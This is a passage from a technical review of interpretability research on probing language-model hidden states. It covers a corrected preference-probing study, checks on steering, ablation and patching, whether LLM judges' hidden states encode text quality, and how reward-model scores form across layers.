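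Researchers also compare probes with the model's own answers. When Choo and colleagues asked the four models to classify the same requests, the models got only 54 to 69% right. But the probes had 1,600 labelled examples and the models had four, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the models have the information and fail to pass it on. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Suppose a model scores answers 0 and 1 as (5, 1) when 0 is correct and as (5, 3) when 1 is correct. It always answers 0, while a probe on its hidden states is always right. The information still reaches the output, because the second score differs between the two cases. The model goes wrong only in the final step, where it picks the higher score.

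### The correction of a 95% result

The history of one study shows how much these controls can matter. *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tests whether human preference is encoded in the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B, a language model that passes them through the same layers up to four times. The labels came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose between two replies in a conversation. Kirin kept Ouro's weights fixed and trained an "evaluator", a network with about 5 million parameters that takes the hidden states for two replies and returns one score. A positive score favours the first reply.

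The first version, from April 2026, reported 95.2% accuracy for the evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe. Reward models trained on the full dataset typically reach 72 to 75%, and Kirin puts disagreement among the raters at 25 to 30%, so both figures should have looked suspiciously high. Kirin audited the work and published corrections in July.

| Version | Evaluator | Linear probe on pairs |
|---|---|---|
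| April 2026 | 95.2% | 84.5% |
| July 2026 | 63.9% | 56.5% |

The evaluator's accuracy was wrong because the preferred reply always came first. An evaluator can then score well by favouring whatever comes first. To separate this habit from a response to content, one scores each pair in both orders. If s₁ is the score with the preferred reply first and s₂ the score with it second, then

content = (s₁ − s₂)/2 and order = (s₁ + s₂)/2

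Suppose one pair scores +1.8 with the preferred reply first and +0.6 with it second. Its content part is 0.6 and its order part is 1.2, so the evaluator favours the preferred reply and also adds 1.2 for whichever reply comes first. Another pair scores +0.9 and +1.5, which gives a content part of −0.3 and the same order part. Here the evaluator favours the wrong reply, but the 1.2 for coming first outweighs this when the preferred reply is first. A test that always uses that order includes only the +1.8 and the +0.9, so it counts both pairs as correct.

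In Kirin's audit, the order part averaged 1.26 and was about one and a half times as large as the content part. The evaluator was right on 94.8% of the 8,552 test pairs when the preferred reply came first, and on 19.5% when it came second. The content part had the right sign on 63.9% of pairs.

Kirin had checked for this kind of problem. An earlier evaluator had reached 100% accuracy by giving every pair a score of about +13, and swapping the replies had exposed this. The later evaluator's scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94, which Kirin took as a sign that it responded to the content. But correlation ignores any constant added to all the scores, so it could not reveal a fixed bonus for the reply shown first. Accuracy during training, with the pairs in random order, was only 64%, which was another warning sign, but Kirin had attributed it to a misleading training metric.

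The linear probe had a different fault: its test rows came from the same pairs as its training rows. Kirin turned each pair into two rows, the difference d = h_chosen − h_rejected and its negative, −d, and then split the rows at random. A linear probe without a constant term always gives −d the opposite score to d, so a probe that has memorised the label of d also gets −d right. The hidden states had 2,048 entries and there were only 1,000 training examples, so the probe could easily memorise their labels.

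This leak can produce high accuracy even when the labels are noise. Suppose 80% of the rows go into the training set. About 80% of the test rows then have their mirror image in the training set. A probe that memorises the training set perfectly gets those rows right and guesses the rest, so it scores about 80% + 20%/2 = 90%. Testing with shuffled labels reveals the leak only if the researcher shuffles which reply counts as preferred before making the two rows. Shuffling the finished rows gives d and −d unrelated labels, so accuracy drops to 50%, which hides the leak. When Kirin split by pair, with 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 for testing, the probe's accuracy was 56.5%.

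The same kind of leak lowered accuracy in a third result instead of raising it. Kirin had trained a probe to label single replies as chosen or rejected, and for 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. Two replies to one prompt probably have similar hidden states, so a probe that has memorised one as "chosen" tends to label the other "chosen" too, which is always wrong. Accuracy was 21.75%, far below chance. The first version treated this as a central finding about how the model stores preference, but accuracy was 54.2% once the leak was removed.

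After all this, Ouro's hidden states still predict the raters' choices better than chance, but less well than an ordinary reward model does. Surface features may explain part of the remaining accuracy. The norm (length) of the hidden-state vector can predict the preferred reply about as well as the linear probe in the July version. The first version ruled out the norm as a shortcut because it picked the preferred reply only 43% of the time, but reversing each pick would make it right 57% of the time.

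### Stored per reply or as a comparison

Kirin originally concluded that the model encodes preference mainly as a relation between two replies, and hardly at all as a property of each one, because probes on differences between replies did far better than probes on single replies. After the July corrections, the gap was 2.3 percentage points.

No gap between linear probes could support this conclusion, because

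w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

A linear probe on the difference between two replies' hidden states computes w·(h_A − h_B), which equals w·h_A − w·h_B, the difference between two separate scores. Any such probe can therefore also score single replies, and choosing the reply with the higher score gives exactly the same choices. Giving the two replies separate weights, u·h_A + v·h_B, doesn't avoid this, because the content part of that expression, ½(u − v)·(h_A − h_B), has the same form.

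The gap more likely comes from how the probes learn. A probe trained on single replies is exposed to all the variation between prompts, while subtraction cancels much of it. When Kirin used the single-reply probe's scores to rank the two replies in each pair, accuracy was 55.5%, only one percentage point below that of the probe trained on differences.

Telling the two accounts apart requires a function that cannot be split into a separate score for each reply. For example, clarity might decide the choice only when both replies are correct. A nonlinear evaluator can express such a rule if it takes both replies as input, but not if it scores each reply separately. Kirin's nonlinear evaluator takes both replies as input and has a corrected accuracy of 63.9%. The first version reported 65% for the best nonlinear scorer of single replies, but Kirin has since withdrawn the comparison and gives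 no corrected figure for that scorer, so the question remains open.

Even a clear advantage for the evaluator would be little evidence about comparisons inside Ouro, because the model processed each conversation separately. Its hidden states for one reply cannot contain anything about the other, so only the evaluator can compare them. Studying comparisons within the model would require putting both replies into one prompt, as Maiya and colleagues did.

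### Steering, ablation and patching

Kirin's corrected results concern only decodability, or whether probes can read information from the model's hidden states. Kirin reports that in follow-up work on the same model, interventions meant to use that information did not improve performance.

Besides steering, researchers use two main interventions, ablation and patching. Ablation removes the component of the hidden state along w. For a w of length one, it replaces h with

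h − (w·h)w

In the earlier example, where w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and h = (2, −1, 0.5), the projection is 1.6. Subtracting 1.6w from h gives (1.04, −1, −0.78), whose projection is zero. Patching replaces a hidden state with one from a run on a different input. To find where a judge's verdict forms, Mukherjee and Sitaram took the replacement states from a run with the two answers in the opposite order.

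A large enough change to a hidden state in any direction will alter the output, so researchers compare w with random vectors of the same length. Gilg and colleagues, for instance, found no effect from a random direction at the strength where their own direction worked. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a random vector mostly lies outside the directions that later layers respond to. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any particular direction is typically around 1/64. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses random vectors of matched length throughout and adds vectors of matched covariance for some tests.

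Researchers also have to check that the intervention hasn't broken the model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked a model for one-word answers and interpreted an effect only if the outputs were still "True" or "False". Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much steering changed next-word predictions after neutral sentences. This divergence is the average of log(p₀/p₁) over the words the unsteered model would predict, where p₀ and p₁ are a word's probabilities without and with steering. Sadeghi and Becker then compared directions at strengths that gave the same divergence, so that no direction could appear more effective just by disturbing the model more.

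Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from a close variant of the best linear classifier to the difference in means, like the ridge directions in the earlier two-entry example. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% stronger steering effect than the difference in means, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for probing and steering.

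A direction can pass all these checks and still control something other than what its name suggests. Gao and colleagues extracted directions from multiple-choice questions on whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). Steering raised the score of the target answer relative to the alternative by 4.63 on a log scale. They then reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, and steered with the same directions. Steering still favoured the original letters, by 3.00, while the effect on the intended meanings was −0.33, so the directions had mostly captured the answer letters. On another dataset, of moral judgements about actions, the effect did follow the meaning, so each direction has to be tested separately.

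### Why causal use is the hardest to show

Decodability and causal influence together do not establish causal use. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for good texts and −1 for bad ones, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, but it is zero for every ordinary text. Let w = (0.71, 0.71). The projection onto w is 0.71 for good texts and −0.71 for bad ones, so a probe is always right. Adding 2w raises the second entry to 1.42, and ablating w turns the good state (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). Both interventions change the output because they change the second entry, but the model never uses the information about quality, which is only in the first.

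Patching the whole state would expose the mistake in this case. The second entry is zero in both runs, so replacing (1, 0) with (−1, 0) has no effect. But whole states also contain everything else that differs between two real texts, such as length, topic and wording, so if the output changes, the researcher cannot attribute the change to w. Editing only w is much more specific, but it can create states that the model never produces, a problem that patching whole states avoids.

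Ablations that have no effect are also hard to interpret, as Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained tiny models on sequences such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. On harder versions of the task, probes could predict the depth of nesting with a correlation of 0.67, yet ablating the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point.

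Sharma and colleagues also edited the vectors that determine where attention goes, and found that the decoded directions help to direct it. An ablation without effect may therefore show only that the model doesn't need the direction at that place, or that it has another copy of the information elsewhere, rather than that it doesn't use the information at all.

Tiwari and colleagues tested which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely, took a probe that distinguishes true from false statements, and used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |w·d|, and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high in both flipped 13 to 27% of the answers,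 depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only in alignment flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

As expected, features chosen for their effect on the answer had more effect on it, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features those would be. One reason is that a feature contributes f(w·d) to the probe's score, so even a well-aligned feature adds nothing to a text's score when its activity f is zero. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, the features they selected flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for those chosen by alignment alone.

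The flips also went almost entirely one way. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed from "False" to "True". The model did not become more accurate. The features clearly influence the answer, but this pattern would also fit features that only push the model towards the word "True".

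## Do hidden states encode the quality of a text?

Developers often have one large language model (LLM) grade the output of another. The grader, called an LLM judge, reads instructions, a user's question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and to label training data when human raters would be too slow or expensive.

Most research on whether hidden states encode quality uses language models as judges, because a probe's predictions can then be compared with the judge's verdict. If a probe on the judge's hidden states agrees with human ratings better than the verdict does, the states contain information about those ratings that is missing from the verdict.

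### How a judge produces a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, taken from the benchmark MT-Bench. The model must compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other properties, ignore their order and length, and end with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. With other prompts, the model rates a single answer, often from 1 to 5, using a rubric that describes each level.

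Single ratings are not very reliable. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate the same answers ten times each. For the most consistent judges, 70 to 80% of the ratings matched the judge's most common rating for that answer, and for others only 40 to 50% did. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated pairs of answers from 1 to 5, it gave the answer that GPT-4 preferred a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same rating in 42.5%.

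Some of this can be fixed without looking at hidden states. A judge assigns a probability to each possible rating, so we can average the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.4 to a rating of 5, the average is 4.4, which can break a tie with another answer whose most likely rating is also 4.

Girrbach and colleagues compared this weighted average with probes on the hidden state just before the rating. With Phi-4, both methods picked the preferred answer in about 80% of pairs across ten benchmarks, against 74% for ordinary ratings. With Qwen3 14B, the weighted average reached 64% and the probe 78%, so the probe was most useful where the model's output probabilities were poor. The probes did worse on benchmarks that score the rating itself. For Phi-4, their ratings correlated at about 0.47 with the reference ratings, compared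 with 0.59 for the weighted average. A probe may therefore be more accurate than a judge's stated rating but less accurate than the weighted average.

### Answers that look better but are worse

The largest gap between verdicts and probes comes from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, in which the better-looking answer is deliberately the worse one. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on it, presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The verdicts agreed with the human labels on 45.6% of pairs, below chance, while probes on the judges' hidden states averaged 84.6%. On the easy part of LLMBar, the same judges' verdicts had a median agreement of 89%.

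However, a rule that always picks the shorter answer scores 79.9%. Unlike the judges, the probes had seen labels from this benchmark and could have learned from them that the shorter answer usually wins, which could account for most of the 39-point gap. Mukherjee and Sitaram's correction for length and eight other surface features, described earlier, lowers the probes' score to 68.6%. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probes scored 68.4% and the judges' verdicts 48.2%. This subset gives the fairest comparison because length helps neither side, and it still shows a gap of 20 points.

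Maiya and colleagues had earlier tested probes on LLMBar in a way that avoids this problem. They trained the probes only on the ordinary parts of the benchmark and tested them on the adversarial parts, so the probes could not learn from the training labels that the adversarial pairs favour plain answers. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, both the probes and the prompted judge did worse on the adversarial subsets, but the probes declined less on all but one of them. The hidden states therefore carried some information about which answer followed the instruction, beyond what a rule about appearances would give.

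### Where probes improve on the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on eight benchmarks with the same 50 judges. The table gives the average accuracy of the verdict with the answers in one order, of the verdict averaged over both orders, and of the hidden-state probe. The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict | Both orders | Probe |
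|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

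The probe's lead over the single-order verdict nearly disappears on HH-RLHF, where averaging over both orders works better than the probe. Kirin's corrected linear probe reached a similar 56.5% on that dataset with a different model.

The probe tends to gain more over the judge's verdict on benchmarks where length better predicts the human label, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram call the accuracy in the length column a surface-confound score and recommend checking it before training a probe. They take the correlation as a sign that probes help when surface features mislead the judge's output.

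Length could explain the correlation equally well, because a probe with access to labels can use length wherever length predicts the label. The gain of a length-only classifier over the verdict (the length column minus the verdict column) has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the length column. So we would see much the same correlation even if the hidden states contained nothing useful except length.

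The surface controls don't fully settle the question either. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict the label with 98% accuracy, and after they were removed, the probe was only 8.6 points better than with shuffled labels. Because the labels are so closely tied to surface features, removing those features probably removes much of the information about quality as well. MT-Bench is more informative because length predicts its labels poorly. There the probe beat the length-only classifier by about 14 points and the two-order verdict by 6.

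Mukherjee and Sitaram also predicted that probes would give no advantage when a judge rates one answer at a time, because a judge can't favor the longer or first answer when there is only one. They tested this on Samiksha and Pariksha, two sets of answers in Indian languages that people had rated against a rubric. As predicted, the probes did no better than the judges' ratings, but both had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.006 and 0.013 for the judges, 0.017 and −0.053 for the probes). Each test also had only 80 human ratings, so the result is weak evidence about whether probes help with single ratings in general.

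### Editing the judges' hidden states

The results so far concern what can be decoded from hidden states. Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on 41 of the judges while they ran, to find out what influences their verdicts.

Researchers patched in hidden states from a run with the two answers swapped, at ten depths in each model. The verdict first flipped at a median of 58% of the way through the layers. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding step to earlier layers, did not reveal the final verdict until 91% of the way through. Middle layers can evidently hold information that determines the verdict before the unembedding step can decode it. The depths are approximate because each judge's estimate is based on 8 to 12 pairs.

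Other interventions targeted the judges' biases. An attention step has several heads, each of which moves information between tokens separately. Ablating the heads most responsible for position bias reduced that bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. For length bias, Mukherjee and Sitaram extracted a direction from each judge and projected it out of the hidden states, which changed a measure of the preference for longer answers from 0.41 to −0.11.

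But removing the length bias did not improve the judges' agreement with human labels. If the judges were using good information about quality, and length was merely overriding it, we would expect some improvement. The depth at which a judge's verdict first flipped was also almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much a probe could improve on the judge. The experiments show that position and length causally influence the verdicts, but they don't show whether the judges used the information about quality that the probes found.

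### Ratings of single summaries

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) did find an advantage for probes on single ratings. They used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 articles. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and the study used the median of the three experts' ratings as the label.

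Two 27-billion-parameter judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rated the summaries with a separate prompt for each criterion. Haldar and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, and decomposed it into features with a sparse autoencoder. They kept the features that were active disproportionately often on either the summaries the experts rated highly or those they rated poorly. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion for Gemma 3 and 44 to 75 for Qwen 3.5. With shuffled ratings, the same procedure kept only 2 to 6.

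A probe on these features then predicted the expert ratings of 320 other summaries. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement. The "refitted" columns come from a control in which a classifier learned to predict the expert ratings from the judge's five output probabilities alone.

| Criterion | Gemma 3 rating | Gemma 3 refitted | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 rating | Qwen 3.5 refitted | Qwen 3.5 probe |
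|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.592 |

The probe did better than the judge's rating in seven of the eight cases, though its two leads on relevance are small enough to be noise. The rating was clearly better for Gemma 3 on consistency. Probes on the full hidden state gave broadly similar results to probes on the selected features.

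The apparent gain from hidden states is largest for fluency, where a probe on the full hidden state raises agreement for Gemma 3 from −0.419 to 0.581. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the judges usually rated them lower, perhaps partly because the summaries are all in lower case and the judges were prompted to check capitalisation. The judges still ranked the summaries in roughly the right order, so much of the error lay in where they placed them on the scale. Refitting the output probabilities, without any hidden states, achieves about four-fifths of this gain, bringing agreement to 0.380. The remaining fifth is the better estimate of what the hidden states add.

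Surface features explain less here than on LLMBar. A probe trained on 13 measurements of the summaries, such as length, punctuation and repeated phrases, reached 0.138 on coherence and did no better than chance on the other criteria. A stronger baseline would use the vectors of a separate text encoder, as Choo and colleagues did for user requests.

A bigger worry is that the training and test summaries overlap in their articles and systems. Haldar and colleagues matched the distribution of expert ratings across the two sets but let the same articles and systems appear in both. Differences between systems explain up to 31% of the variance in the expert ratings, so a probe could score well by detecting a system's style and predicting that system's usual rating. Haldar and colleagues reply that features selected for a criterion always predicted it better than features pooled from all four criteria,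 which they would not expect if the probes relied on system identity. This reply is only partly convincing because systems have different strengths, so a probe for fluency could still learn which systems write fluently. Testing the probes on systems left out of the training set would check this directly.

In seven of the eight cases, more features marked poor summaries than good ones. For consistency, Gemma 3 had 66 features for poor summaries and 21 for good ones. The imbalance in the ratings could produce this pattern on its own, so the pattern doesn't establish that the judges represent quality as the absence of flaws. On consistency, the experts rated 1,155 of the 1,280 training summaries 4 or 5, so a feature that is active only on good summaries is hard to distinguish from one that is active on all summaries, while a feature that is active only on the 125 poor ones is easier to identify.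 On coherence, where good and poor summaries were about equally common, the difference was small for Gemma 3 and reversed for Qwen 3.5, which had 36 features for good summaries and 21 for poor ones. On relevance, however, both judges had about 2.6 features for poor summaries per feature for good ones, which is more than we would expect from the imbalance.

We also don't know what the features represent. Of Gemma 3's 140 selected features, 113 have automatically generated descriptions, most of which have no evident connection with judging a summary. About a quarter of the 140 concern numbers or quantities, and 15% concern code. This may be because the hidden state comes from the token just before the judge writes a number. Some of the features could be involved in producing the rating rather than in assessing the text.

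### Creative writing and raters who disagree

The 2026 benchmark *JudgeBreak* covers a much wider range of standards, with 95 evaluation settings that include creative writing, summaries, safety and ten languages. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B chose the better text in 78.1% of pairs on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or for GPT-5.4 as a judge without examples. The probes won only 43 of the 95 settings, so their average lead must come from large margins in some of them. Choosing the layer by cross-validation added 8 points on average, as much as the lead itself. A GPT-5.4 judge with an optimised prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks.

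The largest margin was on creative writing that experts had rated on 14 dimensions, where the probes reached 96% accuracy and reward models scored 11 to 15%. Reversing the reward models' choices would make them right 85 to 89% of the time, so their scores tracked something close to the experts' standard, but in the opposite direction. The probes' labels supplied the correct direction, and that alone could account for much of the 80-point gap.

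Whether a model can recognise good fiction depends on whose ratings define "good", because raters apply different standards. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built LitBench from pairs of stories on Reddit. The best judge they tested without further training agreed with human preferences 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance.

Probes have little consistent signal to learn from when raters disagree. Every method in *JudgeBreak* scored 57% or lower on a dataset of preferences from different cultures and on judgements of creativity from Chatbot Arena. Labels that vary from rater to rater limit what any method can predict unless it is also given the rater's identity, so these scores don't show that the hidden states lack the relevant information.

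### What a supervised probe recovers

A supervised probe learns its standard of quality from the labels, so the probes' success doesn't support the inference that the model has an internal scale of quality that its verdicts reflect poorly.

If we reversed every label in SummEval, so that incoherent summaries counted as good, logistic regression would return −w instead of w, with the same accuracy. The labels also determine how much weight each feature gets, as with the two panels that valued correctness and clarity differently. High accuracy therefore shows only that the hidden states contain the features that the raters' standard depends on.

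In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 rate solutions to mathematics and science problems for properties such as logicality and fluency, then trained probes on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict the ratings. On most tasks, the probes' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was more than 20% higher than that of the small models' own ratings. Li and colleagues conclude that evaluating a text requires less capacity than writing one. But the experiment measures agreement with DeepSeek-V3, so if DeepSeek-V3 overrates fluent solutions that contain a mistake, a perfect probe will overrate them too.

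Labels also complicate the comparison with the verdict, because the judge usually gives its verdict without any. Mukherjee and Sitaram used 256 human labels to train a probe and, separately, to fine-tune the judge lightly by training a small set of added weights. Averaged over four judges and three benchmarks, accuracy was 55.0% for the original verdict, 63.4% for the probe and 72.4% after fine-tuning. The probe did better in other comparisons. It beat one full fine-tuning run with default settings by 75.3% to 65.9%, and Maiya and colleagues found that probes beat fine-tuning with 5,000 examples in the Gemma 2 family. At least some of what looks like hidden information about quality is therefore information about how these particular raters judge, which fine-tuning can also bring into the verdict.

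If hidden states encoded a single scale of quality, probes trained on one set of labels should also work on another. One result from Girrbach and colleagues supports this. They trained some probes without ratings, using answers from strong models as positive examples and answers from weaker models as negative ones. With Phi-4, these probes identified the preferred answer in 79% of pairs, compared with 80% for probes trained on preference labels. The two kinds of label must therefore have a good deal in common. They could both reflect quality in a broad sense, but they could also reflect length and formatting, which may differ between strong and weak models.

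Other results are evidence against a single scale of quality. A probe that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when they applied it to RewardBench 2. This could happen if the probe had learned to favour short answers and RewardBench 2 rewarded long ones. When they trained the probe on all but one benchmark and tested it on the one left out, it beat the verdict on only one of the eight. A probe trained on a different pooling of the datasets did transfer, with a gain of 3 points.

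The features that Haldar and colleagues selected also differed between criteria. They selected features separately on two halves of the training summaries and measured what share of the smaller feature set was also in the larger one. For Gemma 3, the overlap was 86% when both halves used the same criterion and 62% when they used different ones. For Qwen 3.5, it was 83% and 40%. This is suggestive, but the judge had a different prompt for each criterion, which could change the hidden states even if its assessment of the summary were the same.

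I therefore think hidden states contain information about many standards of quality, including some that goes beyond the surface features researchers have measured. The supervised results could all occur even if the model didn't combine that information into a single scale of its own.

### A direction found without labels

The best evidence that hidden states encode something more than the labels comes from the unsupervised probes of Maiya and colleagues. These take the first principal component of the centred differences between the hidden states of prompts with "1" and "2" filled in as the answer. They use ratings only to decide which end of the direction means what.

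On MT-Bench, this direction predicted the raters' majority choice with an F1 score of about 0.8, roughly as well as a supervised probe. Across three datasets of text quality and three of common-sense reasoning, the unsupervised probes beat prompting in every case tested except one, which involved the smallest model. The most salient difference tracked the judgement here, probably because the two prompts differ in little else. In general it need not be the difference a researcher wants, which was the objection to contrast-consistent search.

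The unsupervised direction was also similar across datasets. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, most pairs of unsupervised directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7, while similarities between supervised directions were close to zero. An unsupervised direction from any of the other datasets scored 0.76 on SummEval. A supervised probe trained on ratings of other news summaries scored only 0.66 on SummEval, but one trained to choose sensible endings for short stories scored 0.77.

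That last result makes it unlikely that the shared direction is a scale of text quality. One of the common-sense datasets contains questions about which of two events happened first, and neither event is a better piece of writing. In all the tasks, the prompt contains a question and a filled-in answer, which the model may represent as right or wrong. The direction seems to track that judgement, whatever the question was. One could test this by asking which summary is less coherent. The better summary would still score higher if the direction tracks quality, but the worse one would score higher if it tracks agreement with the answer.

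On this reading, the unsupervised result is evidence that the model evaluates text by the criterion in the prompt, and that its evaluations agree fairly well with those of human raters. The result is more like the directions for truth than a general scale of quality.

Maiya and colleagues also tested whether the judges need the direction. They removed it from the last token's hidden state after every layer and had five models judge MT-Bench again. The changes in F1 score ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. The models may have other copies of the information, as in the bracket-matching experiments. Maiya and colleagues also suggest that the probes may read the hidden state one step too late. By then the prompt already contains the filled-in answer, so the direction may reflect the model's assessment of an answer it has apparently given, and the model might not use it when choosing an answer one token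 earlier.

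## Directions fitted to human choices: reward models and steering

Removing a probe's direction from a judge's hidden states can leave its verdicts unchanged, which makes it hard to tell whether the judge uses the direction. For one direction in a reward model, the answer is clear. Most reward models compute their score as

r = w·h + b

where h is the final hidden state at the end of the reply, and training has fitted w and b to raters' choices. We can read w directly from the model's weights instead of searching for it, and the model must use it, because the score is the projection onto it. The constant b cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt:

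r(A) − r(B) = w·(h_A − h_B)

Training usually changes the layers that produce h as well as w, so developers could probably fix w at a random vector and those layers would learn to encode the relevant information along it. The existence of w therefore doesn't show that the original language model had a preference direction. Examining what the earlier layers encode along w would be more informative.

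### Where the score forms

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for following the score back through the layers. Because the residual stream is a running sum, projecting each term onto w splits the score into contributions:

r = w·e + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + … + w·a_L + w·m_L + b

Here e is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the attention step and the MLP in each of the L layers. A 32-layer model has 64 of these outputs. The split is exact except that a normalisation step before the head rescales the whole sum by a factor that differs between texts.

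The library can also project the running sum after each layer onto w, which shows how the gap between a preferred and a rejected reply develops. Nadaf applied this to about 695 pairs from RewardBench and two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. In Skywork, which has a single head, the gap first reached half its final size 90 to 93% of the way through the layers, depending on the type of pair. In ArmoRM, the figure was 64 to 78% and varied much more from pair to pair. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt, but the library uses the plain average of the 19 directions as w, so the ArmoRM figures describe a somewhat different score from the one the model gives.

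Even if the gap along w appears only in Skywork's late layers, the middle layers may already encode which reply is better along another direction. The last layers would then move this information onto w. Mukherjee and Sitaram found something similar in LLM judges, where swapping hidden states could flip the verdict at much earlier layers than those where the unembedding step could decode it.

Nadaf also compared each component's contribution with the effect of patching in its output from the other reply, and the two measures disagreed. For one pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but almost no patching effect. The first two MLPs had the largest patching effects, at 30.31 and 11.53 points. Across three pairs, the rank correlation between the sizes of the contribution and the patching effect averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027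 in ArmoRM.

Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other paths compensate when a late MLP changes, but nothing can make up for damage to an early layer. This can't be right for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. Patching it should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two replies. If that change is near zero, the last MLP probably adds about the same amount to both replies, so its large contribution has little to do with which reply scores higher.

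The patching results also have a problem, because an effect of 30 points is almost five times the 6.4-point average gap between preferred and rejected replies on the helpfulness pairs. Patching an early layer combines the words of one reply with early computations on another, which could easily produce hidden states that no real text would. I think contributions and patching effects are not interchangeable, but a single pair per category is too little to show which components matter.

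Nadaf next extracted directions for six concepts and compared them with w. In Skywork, the cosines ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Adding the agreement direction to the hidden state raised the score nearly linearly, by 1.002 points per unit. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the concept is locally linear, but we would expect a straight line from the head alone, because adding any vector v to the final hidden state changes the score by w·v per unit. If this explanation is right, the effects of the six directions should also be proportional to their cosines with w, and they nearly were.

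Confidence and hedging both raised the score, which is odd because they are close to opposites. The six directions may share a component, such as the length of the example replies, that has little to do with the concepts they are named after.

### One score, several properties

Like any linear probe, a reward head can mix several properties in one number, so a correct but confusing reply can get the same score as a clear but incorrect one. The hidden state may still distinguish the two, so researchers can probe it for each property separately.

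Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built the MRMBench benchmark to do this. It trains linear classifiers on a reward model's frozen final hidden states to predict labels for six properties. The table compares a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama 3.1 8B baseline on the version with two labels per property.

| Property | Reward model | Baseline |
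|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 66.3% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% |

Only harmlessness improves much. Some of the other accuracies may also be less informative than they appear. Five of the eleven reward models in the main results score exactly 90.9% on complexity, although they differ in size and training. Their classifiers most likely gave every reply the same label, which was right for 90.9% of the test set. If so, an accuracy of 91.1% would be only 0.2 percentage points better than giving every reply that label without reading it.

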